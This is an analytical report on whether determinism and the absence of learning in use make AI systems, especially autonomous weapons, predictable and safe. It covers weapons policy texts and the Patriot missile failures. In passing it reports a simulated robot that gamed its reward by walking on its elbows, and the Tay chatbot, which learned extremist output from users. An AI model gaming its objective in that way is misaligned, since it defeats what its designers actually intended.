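# Determinism and Predictability as Safety Criteria for Learned AI Systems

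## What determinism, adaptation and predictability mean for a trained network

A computer program is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. Engineers who build safety-critical software for aircraft, medical devices or missile defences have long preferred such programs, partly because a fault found in testing will recur under the same conditions, so they can trace it. Some rules and proposals extend this preference to artificial intelligence, accepting fixed, repeatable programs but treating programs that keep learning in use as suspect, especially for weapons. This approach assumes that repeatable behaviour is predictable. That assumption is reasonable for a short program that a person wrote line by line, but much less obviously so for a neural network, which can repeat its behaviour exactly and still surprise everyone who built it. For neural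 networks, the distinction between fixed and learning systems may therefore not match the actual risk.

### How a network turns an observation into an action

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large networks have billions of them, and nobody chooses them by hand. In training, developers run the network on an example, measure how far the output is from the one they wanted, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over many examples. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, replaces the worked examples with a numerical reward based on how well each attempt went.

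Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. A developer can print every parameter of a policy and still not have the rule in a form that a person could read and check. Sometimes the rule is one that nobody had in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes a simulated six-legged robot rewarded for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. The robot learned to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows, with no foot contact.

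After training, developers usually freeze the parameters, test the frozen system and release it. The ICRC reported in 2019 that most civilian applications kept training and use separate in this way, because combining them led to more errors. Its example of a system that combined them is a chatbot that Microsoft put online in 2016, which kept learning from real-time data and soon began producing extremist statements. A system learns in use if its parameters or decision rules change after deployment, from new data, without a new release. A frozen system can still carry information forward while its parameters stay fixed, as a language model does when its earlier replies become part of its input.

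*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the last step, from observation to action, with a toy customer-support agent. The agent has received the words "refund order please" and must pick one of four moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The network reduces the message to two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5. Each move has its own learned weights. The weights for looking up the order are 2.0 and 1.0, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other moves score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

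The simplest way to choose is to take the top score, so the agent looks up the order, and does so every time it gets this message. In language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the name for this is greedy decoding. The alternative is to sample. The program first turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score of option i and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the four moves get probabilities of about 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The program then draws a number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.637 means looking up the order, anything from there to 0.839 means escalating the case, and so on up the scale. A lower temperature concentrates the choice: at T = 0.5 the top move has a probability of 0.869, while at T = 2 it has only 0.453. The formula breaks down at zero, since it would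 divide by zero, and software generally treats that setting as a request for greedy decoding (though commercial services often fail to repeat themselves even then).

Even sampling is less random than it sounds, because the draws normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that starts from a number called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and gives both the same seed. On matching software and an ordinary processor, the two copies should sample identical text. Whether a sampling system is deterministic therefore depends on whether the seed counts as part of its internal state. Users of a deployed system rarely know or control the seed, so they can reasonably call the system random.

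### Deterministic and frozen

People discussing safe software often conflate four properties: deterministic, frozen, reliable and predictable. The first two describe the software's mechanism. Reliability is how often the software does what it is meant to do, and predictability is what someone can know about its behaviour beforehand.

Determinism and lack of adaptation are easy to conflate. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* combined them by defining a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and "does not change with use". A language model that samples from fixed parameters meets only the second condition, since its output can vary for the same input. Real systems exist in all four combinations of deterministic or not and adaptive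 or not.

| | Frozen | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | A rule-based air-defence system that fires when an incoming object's speed and path fall within set ranges | The junk-mail filter in the Thunderbird email program, which updates its word statistics when the user marks a message as junk |
| **Random** | GPT-2 with sampling | Microsoft's Personalizer, which chose web content for visitors, partly at random, and retrained on their responses |

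The junk-mail filter is deterministic in the strict sense, because it computes the same score whenever it is given the same message and the same word statistics. After the user marks another forty messages, the statistics are different and the same message may land in a different folder. The FDA similarly describes adaptive algorithms as ones that may give different outputs for the same input before and after an update. Someone who sees only the messages and the folders could easily mistake this for randomness, although anyone who also had the word statistics could work out every result.

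### A hash, a die and a stopped clock

Reliability and predictability come apart from the machinery, and from each other, in everyday objects.

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 256 bits. The same text gives the same string on every computer. Changing one letter flips about half of the bits, in a pattern that nobody knows how to predict without running the function. The function is deterministic, frozen and very reliable, yet a person who has not run it on a given text can only guess the result. More generally, an observer who lacks the seed and has a realistic amount of computing time cannot distinguish the output of a strong pseudo-random generator from true randomness, even though a short program produced it (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*).

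Running the function takes little compute, so anyone who has the input in advance can get the output. But a car or a missile battery gets its inputs from the world, and nobody can run its software on a scene that has not happened yet. Neural networks also differ from hashes in that similar inputs usually produce similar outputs, which is why engineers can learn something from testing them. The hash example shows only that repeatability alone does not help anyone forecast an output.

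A fair die is the reverse case, because single rolls are unpredictable but the overall result of many rolls is highly predictable. Nobody can guess the next roll with better than a one-in-six chance of being right. But over 6,000 rolls, the number of sixes will fall between roughly 943 and 1,057 about 95% of the time, and a casino can rely on that regularity to make a profit.

A stopped clock is deterministic, does not learn and is easy to predict, but it is wrong at nearly every moment of the day. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a formal theory of the subject, includes an extreme case of the same problem, a system that always produces the worst possible outcome and so has an unpredictability of exactly zero. The paper therefore proposes looking for systems that do well on both predictability and performance.

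### Predictable to whom, and over what range

In all the examples, predictability depends on who is forecasting and what that person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* concludes that, for humans and other finite forecasters, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all". In 1820 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and had enough power of analysis that nothing in the future would be uncertain to it. According to the entry, this idea has tempted people to equate determinism with predictability ever since. No finite observer inside the world has such powers, and in chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow into large ones, forecasts can fail even for a small part of the world over a limited time.

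A usable definition therefore has to name its terms: predictability is how well a stated observer, with stated information, can forecast a system's behaviour over a stated range of situations. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns this into a quantity. Fix a family of forecasting methods and a budget of computing power, memory, time and data. Each forecaster p̂ assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and a scoring rule S compares them with the outcome v that actually occurs, with lower scores for better forecasts. The unpredictability of the system is the average score of the best forecaster in the family:

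Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

For a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is 0.7. Under squared error, a common scoring rule, its average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. More computation can't reduce this error, because the remaining uncertainty is in the coin. For a fully deterministic system, Q does fall to zero if the family contains every computable forecaster. Determinism guarantees little more than that such a perfect forecaster exists. The paper notes that finding it would be intractable in practice, and running it might also take too much computation.

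The paper's main illustration is a set of six imaginary self-driving cars that are equal by the usual measure, with an average performance of 62.5% each. One car's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is. Two more depend on both. The failures of the last two follow no pattern that a simple formula can capture. A passenger with a map can tell when to avoid the car that fails on bends, but has no such guide for the last two. The passenger only needs to predict whether the trip will go well, not each steering movement.

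Predictability depends on the range of situations as much as on the forecaster. Engineers call the conditions for which they have designed, tested and approved a system its operating domain, and a claim of predictability means little unless it specifies that domain. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), ties predictability to the task limits for which designers built a weapon. It treats predictability as a matter of degree, since only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable.

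How predictable a system feels to users is separate from how predictable it is. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a scale for how able users feel to predict what a system will do. In the same study, 20 online workers were asked what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability without being prompted. But a confident user can be wrong, so a score on this scale cannot replace a record of forecasts checked against what happened.

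### The Red Cross definitions

In a March 2019 statement to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) distinguished predictability from reliability. It defined predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will function in the circumstances of use and what effects will result, and reliability as knowledge of how consistently the weapon will function as intended, without failures or unintended effects. Both depend on the weapon's design, but also on the task, the environment and how the weapon interacts with its surroundings.

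The longer ICRC report further divides predictability into a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system works, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it. An anti-personnel landmine may go off every time something above a certain weight presses on it, which makes it reliable and predictable in the narrow sense. But it is unpredictable in the broad sense, because whoever lays it doesn't know who will step on it or when. A landmine contains no software, so this uncertainty comes entirely from its surroundings.

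The report uses the phrase "deterministic (rule-based)", as if the terms were interchangeable, and describes such algorithms as generally predictable in their output for a given input and relatively easy to understand for anyone with the source code. That is mostly true of hand-written rules. But a frozen neural network that always picks its highest-scoring output is also deterministic, and it has no hand-written rules to read. Much of the comfort people take in the word "deterministic" may come from the idea that a person wrote the program and another person can follow it.

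### When the situations change

A frozen system can also become less predictable when its inputs change. Suppose a hospital uses a program to look for tumours in CT scans, and its developers trained and tested it on images from one manufacturer's scanners. The hospital then replaces those scanners with another manufacturer's, which produce images with slightly different contrast and noise. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. The program still gives the same answer each time for the same image, but its error rate was measured on images from the old scanners and may not hold for the new ones. The FDA counts making such software compatible with additional manufacturers' scanners as a modification to the product, even if its intended use stays the same.

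Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that autonomous military systems cannot always be expected to perform in real use exactly as they did in testing, and will be liable to failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". "Impossible to anticipate" is a little too strong for the hospital's case. A radiologist who knows about the new scanners can anticipate trouble, though not which images it will affect, and can have the program tested again on a fresh set. Without knowing about the change, the radiologist has only the old error rate to go on.

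## Weapons rules that single out systems able to learn in use

Most official texts on autonomous weapons say nothing about learning when they define which weapons they cover. Governments have done much of the drafting in Geneva, through a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems that meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group adopted a report in September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes its paragraph 25, which describes such a weapon as "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Hours before the adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told delegates that what matters is what a system can do, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A missile battery running hand-written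 rules and a drone steered by a neural network can both fit this description, whether or not they learn.

Learning also comes up in proposals about which weapons to ban and in rules about what should happen when a weapon changes. These texts set noticeably different limits.

### "Evolution" in China's position papers

China has gone furthest in making learning part of the definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its 2018 position paper gave LAWS five basic characteristics, including "evolution", which means that the device could learn autonomously by interacting with its environment and expand its capabilities beyond human expectations. *China's position on autonomous weapons* describes this definition as an extremely high threshold for regulation. Chinese delegates interviewed for that analysis did not think the definition was narrow, and they expected that weapons with no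 human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries like the United States.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses the same five features to separate "unacceptable" weapons, which China wanted to prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which each state would regulate in its own way. An unacceptable weapon carries a lethal payload, works without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, and kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. It also evolves, in much the same sense as in 2018. China suggested a ban, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, that would cover weapons with all five features.

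China's proposal would ban only weapons that have every feature on its list, so including learning makes the ban narrower. A drone that retrained itself in flight would fall outside the ban if its operators kept a working off switch. So would an unstoppable, indiscriminate weapon that ran on fixed software. A simple anti-personnel mine comes close to being such a weapon, because once buried it needs no human to set it off, cannot be recalled, and explodes under anyone heavy enough. Learning is the only feature on China's list that the mine clearly lacks. It is odd for a list of what makes a weapon unacceptable to exclude one because it cannot learn, although the exclusion would not make the weapon lawful. Other treaties deal with mines, and international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

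"Evolution" also combines two conditions, that a system learns autonomously and that it exceeds human expectations. The first depends on how the software works. The second depends on how well people can forecast its behavior, so the answer may differ between the designer and a soldier with a week's training. A weapon that learned only in ways its designers foresaw would not count as evolving, and neither would a frozen network that surprised them. China's paper itself encouraged more specific criteria for evaluating autonomy and evolution.

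### Retesting under US Directive 3000.09

American policy treats learning as a reason to retest a weapon. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whatever kind of software does the selecting. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, annotated the revised text. He reads one of its requirements as ruling out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography, and he marks as new a requirement that the relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources.

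Machine learning is relevant to the directive because it can change a weapon that has already passed its tests. According to the US Congressional Research Service's summary, a system whose operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, must go through testing and evaluation again to show that it has kept its safety features and still operates as intended. This does not forbid a weapon that learns in the field. Read strictly, though, it would require a weapon whose operating state changed on every flight to be retested after every flight, which few armed forces would tolerate.

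### The clause on real-time machine learning

The Geneva group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to learning more directly. Under its measures for human judgement and control, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The draft did not define mission parameters, but they presumably include things like the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements mentioned in a neighbouring measure.

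On this reading, the clause restricts changes to the mission and names learning as one way they can happen. A hand-written rule that doubled a drone's search area whenever the drone found nothing would also breach the clause.

The clause is less clear about a weapon that keeps its mission but changes how it recognises targets. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack tanks within a ten-kilometre square for two hours, and in flight it adjusts its image recognition to detect tanks hidden under netting. The area, the time limit and the label "tank" stay the same, but the network's parameters determine what the drone treats as a tank. After the adjustment, it may fire at a tractor under a tarpaulin that it would have ignored an hour earlier. Whether the clause covers this change depends on whether a "type of target" means the label or the set of objects the weapon would actually attack. Another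 provision of the same draft fits this case better, because it called for a review of any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

In January 2026, Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported concern about the machine-learning wording in the clause on mission parameters and about the word "significantly". By the group's last session, the version under discussion barred such modifications "unless such modification is executed or authorized by a human". Israel objected to those words, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It argued that a system might lawfully update itself within legal and technical limits that people had set beforehand, with no human involved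 at the time. It wanted the text to rule out only modifications that would violate IHL.

Some limit on mission parameters very probably reached the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Hours before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood paragraph 36(d) not to preclude autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including self-protection and navigation. It would hardly have needed to say so if the limit had been removed. Whether the phrase "real-time machine learning" survived is less certain. Türkiye did not mention it, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not include it in its list of deletions, which does include references to predictability.

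### Why a weapon that changes is a special problem

The best argument for treating learning weapons differently is that a test result applies only to the version tested. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers need evidence of how the weapon performs, but if its software later changes, that evidence describes a version no longer in service.

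All software has this problem, but it is worse for neural networks. A reviewer can compare the old and new versions of a hand-written program line by line. An update to a network may change millions of parameters slightly, and nobody can tell from those changes which objects the weapon now treats as targets.

Learning in wartime adds a danger because the enemy supplies some of the data and has reason to teach the weapon the wrong thing, whereas developers choose the training data for a frozen network. Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay began posting offensive messages within a day of its public release, and its users had far less at stake than an enemy in wartime would.

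Copies of the same system can also come to differ as they learn. If forty identical drones each learn from their own flights, after a week the army has forty different weapons but has done only one legal review. After an unlawful strike, investigators would need to know which version had fired, and they could find out only if somebody had saved it.

A frozen system avoids all of these problems, however opaque it is, because testers can rerun the version used in combat and every copy is the same.

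### Repeating the review

The obvious remedy is to review the weapon again whenever it changes. The ICRC's 2006 guide to the legal review of weapons already covers weapons modified after passing a review. In September 2026 Peru urged the Geneva group to keep its provision on reviewing substantive modifications to existing systems, according to another United Nations transcript.

Someone then has to decide which changes count as substantial. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that Directive 3000.09 does not define a "substantial" model update or specify how often the military should re-evaluate models that it retrains or that learn continually. They prefer the British government's 2024 guidance, which proposes certification and outside audits, but find that it also leaves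 open how to validate adaptive models.

Neither a strict nor a loose threshold for review works well for a weapon that learns during a mission. If every update triggers a review, the weapon has to wait for the reviewers and so cannot really learn in use. If only large updates do, many small ones can add up to a large change that nobody reviews. Reviewers could guard against this by comparing the current version with the last one they approved, rather than with the previous one. But they would have to test the weapon to measure how far its behaviour had moved, and testing is the slow part of a review.

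Repeated review pushes armed forces to collect data in the field, retrain the network at home, test the new version and send it to the whole fleet. The network in each weapon then stays fixed until the next release. This routine keeps most of the benefit of learning from experience, but the weapons cannot adapt within a single mission. US medical regulators have tried approving some changes in advance, which reduces the delay that review causes.

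### What the line leaves out

Most of the networks that armed forces have fielded are probably frozen, like most civilian ones, so a rule about learning in use barely applies to them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise an influential definition, recognisably China's, that covers only systems that expand their capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. They argue that such thresholds exclude most deployed and near-term systems.

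Their own survey lists 26 military systems with AI or unmanned capabilities, 14 of them already deployed. One is the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its targets and reportedly uses AI to identify them. If its targeting network is frozen, a rule based on whether a system can learn in use would put it in the same class as the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals with simple tracking functions, even though most engineers would want quite different evidence before trusting each one.

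Several of the failures that worry Simmons-Edler and colleagues can occur in weapons that do not learn in use. In one scenario, a targeting model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In another, developers train a weapon on data from many climates but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe, and it performs badly in the tropics. Repeated tuning before release can make this worse, because each round fits the network more closely to the test conditions. The hospital with new scanners faced the same kind of distribution shift, but in war the enemy also has reasons to choose terrain that the weapon was not trained or tested on.

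A weapon system can change after lawyers have reviewed it even if none of its software learns. In a post on EJIL: Talk!, the lawyer Aurel Sari considers networks of sensors, analytical software and weapons. Circumstances may determine which sensor spots a target, which part of the network validates it and which weapon fires. Sari argues that, under the characterisation the Geneva group adopted, the combination that makes up the weapon system "cannot necessarily be determined in advance". Even if every component were frozen and fully tested, the combination that fires might be one that nobody had tried.

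Another objection is that a rule about learning regulates a technique, when the problem is what the weapon does with it. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, argues that using AI techniques does not make a function ethically problematic. Few people worry about a robot that uses learned obstacle recognition to plan its path. Automated functions can also be problematic without AI, and the note's example is the anti-personnel mine.

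Mines show that a weapon can behave in a fixed way and still be unacceptable, but that doesn't make learning in the field harmless, and someone can consistently support banning both. Frozen networks are a more serious problem for rules that single out systems able to learn in use, because they are opaque like learning systems and armed forces already use them.

Conn and colleagues propose a public database of autonomous capabilities to replace arguments about whole weapons. Each entry would describe a capability, its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. For facial recognition, one risk is that a weapon fires at everyone with a defined characteristic, such as wearing glasses. Developers would also keep a longer, mostly confidential record for each system, including how its capabilities interact and who is responsible at each stage. Listing technique as one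 item among several seems right, because a tester needs to know whether a target recogniser runs on hand-written rules or a trained network to decide how to test it.

### A definition for AI-enabled weapons

Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead distinguish weapons that rely on machine learning from conventional ones. They propose extra oversight for AI-LAWS, their term for military systems that meet two criteria. First, the system must need machine-learning or AI methods, such as neural networks, to function, and those methods must pose AI-specific risks, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or degrading in unfamiliar environments. Second, the system must be involved in autonomous or semi-autonomous targeting and the use of force, even if it only advises the human who decides.

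This covers the frozen networks that China's criterion leaves out, since a network counts whether or not it keeps learning after release. It also covers more than paragraph 25 of the Geneva report. Software that recommends targets to an officer could meet both criteria, although the officer's decision may keep it outside the Geneva description of an autonomous weapon. Conn and colleagues similarly worry that such advisory systems might greatly increase civilian deaths while falling outside rules written for autonomous weapons.

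The paper's definition is only partly "behavior-based", as the paper calls it. The requirement for machine-learning methods concerns mechanism, and the requirement for involvement in targeting concerns the system's job. The mention of AI-specific risks concerns behaviour, but the criteria set no error rate or test for whether a particular weapon has those risks. Suppose one weapon uses a neural network and another uses hand-written rules, and both mistake civilian lorries for military ones equally often in the same trials. Only the weapon with the network could qualify for extra oversight. That weapon would probably still qualify if its developers halved its error rate, because it would still need machine learning to work and could still fail in unfamiliar places.

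Once a system qualifies, Simmons-Edler and colleagues want overseers to give more weight to its behaviour. They recommend international validation standards with behavioural benchmarks, minimum performance when the context shifts, and records of failures that emerge only after deployment. They would put performance in real-world conditions ahead of interpretability, the effort to explain a model's inner workings. A weapon would therefore be selected for closer review because of its mechanism, then pass or fail on its measured behaviour. This order is practical because an official can find out on the first day of a programme whether a weapon relies on a neural network, but may need years of trials to learn how often it picks the wrong target.

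## The Patriot missile: a fixed program that failed in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot missile system would probably not have faced the extra review that Simmons-Edler and colleagues want for AI-enabled weapons. During the two US wars against Iraq, it ran conventional code with no machine learning, and that code changed only when engineers sent out a new version. Yet in 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. These failures are a useful control case because learning cannot have caused any of them.

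### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never engaged it. A congressional subcommittee asked the US General Accounting Office (GAO) to find out why. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

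When the radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to calculate where it should appear next. The radar then processes only the echoes from that area, known as the range gate. If the radar finds an object there, the computer confirms that it is a Scud. If the time is wrong, the gate is in the wrong place, and the system filters out the real missile.

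The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the software multiplied by one tenth to get seconds. In binary, the digits of one tenth never end: 0.000110011001100… The computer's registers, where it did its arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so it kept 0.00011001100110011001100 and cut off the rest. As Arnold shows in *The Patriot Missile Failure* (2000), this made each tick about 0.000000095 seconds too short. A hundred hours contains 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, so the total error was

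0.000000095 × 3,600,000 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated how far the gate would move as the error grew.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last figure implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At Arnold's figure of 1,676 metres per second, the shift is about 575 metres. Either way, the system lost its target after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

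The missing digits only partly explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, which the software finds by subtracting one clock time from the other. If both times are slightly low, the errors almost cancel. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains why they did not. While adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them.

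Suppose two pulses came one second apart after 100 hours. With the old conversion, their times would be 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567, and the difference would be correct to about a millionth of a second. If only the second pulse used the new conversion, the difference would be 360,001 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds. The incomplete update had turned a harmless conversion error into one that would place the gate a third of a second too far along the Scud's path.

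The Patriot was also used well outside the conditions it was designed for. Its designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, batteries generally stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5. The system therefore experienced distribution shift even though its program involved no learning. A one-hour test would have shown a tracking error of only 7 metres, and repeating the test a thousand times, with a restart before each run, would have given the same result.

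The Army had some warning. On 11 February, the office that maintained the software received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the gate after 8 hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, so after about 20 hours it would reach 50%, at which point the system could not track a Scud. According to GAO, Army officials never used the data to calculate this limit. They assumed that other users did not run their batteries for 8 hours or more.

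They nevertheless corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Because the program was deterministic, anyone who knew both the rate of drift and the battery's running time could have predicted the failure with simple arithmetic, but neither the maintenance office nor the crew had both facts. The maintenance office knew about the drift but assumed short running times, while the crew could tell how long the battery had been on but had no limit to compare it with. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, blames a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors.

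### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters like the Patriot's.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains the classification. The software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. A reply in the encrypted IFF mode would have prevented the engagement, but the aircraft's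 IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also had no codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.

The crew, rather than the system, decided to launch, and they had about one minute to do so. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. They also had a poor view of the surrounding air traffic because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

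### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, the Army told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution failed.

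On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's account differs, though perhaps not by much, since he calls the order to make ready "tantamount to an order to engage". The summary also states that two batteries each reported a missile, which made the operators at both batteries and the command centre more confident. *Machine Failing* notes that Patriot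 radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. If that happened here, both reports could have come from the same interference, so the second did not independently confirm the first.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed these shootdowns and a third incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his F-16. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly and that air-defence systems shared too little information. It also criticised the Patriot's "largely automatic" operating protocol and the training of its operators to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

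With so few real targets, even a tiny error rate matters. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A trial with 1,000 flights would have roughly a 90% chance of missing the problem. The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, because at least eight of the nine engagements succeeded and no attacking missile caused damage or deaths.

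### What people knew beforehand

The 2003 failures were at least partly foreseen. Training exercises had repeatedly shown the IFF problems. *Machine Failing*, citing Scharre, reports that operational tests had also shown that Patriots might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor covered it in operator training.

Hawley had warned about automatic mode in 1992. The mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system built to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to misidentify. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. The system's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 then led to trust that Hawley considers unwarranted. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that his 1992 paper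 had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in that war.

Hawley calls such incidents "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways. *Machine Failing* accepts that the term fits the false tracks in the F/A-18 case fairly well, but argues that much of the rest was preventable. The evidence on the Tornado seems to fit the second view better. The people responsible for the Patriot could not have predicted which friendly aircraft it would mistake for a missile, or when, but they had enough information to expect that it would eventually make that mistake.

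Repeatable software may even have encouraged misplaced trust. Hawley notes that long periods of successful operation make operators complacent and less likely to carry out sensible checks. A program that handles routine traffic the same way every day builds a long record of success, but that record is little evidence of how it will handle a descending aircraft with a broken transponder.

### Investigating a fault, and whether a network would allow it

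Determinism did make the Dhahran failure easier to diagnose. GAO's staff examined the assembly-language programs and the machine instructions that caused the inaccuracy, and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. Because the error followed a fixed rule, Skeel could largely identify it from the published figures alone. The errors after 8 and 100 hours were both very nearly 2⁻²⁰ of the elapsed time, which pointed to a shortened binary version of one tenth.

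But even with repeatable software, investigators can replay an accident only if they have its inputs. The Patriot of 1991 had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach external ones because they feared an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use them, and their data revealed the drift. The Defense Science Board wrote that for the 2003 incidents there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

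Being able to read the Patriot's code did not make the problem easy to fix, and some of the remedies in 2003 did not depend on the code. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, reports that after the F/A-18 was lost, operators were told not to use fully automatic modes. The Air Force also barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, so the restriction effectively removed the Patriot from combat. The Army later improved training and oversight, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades.

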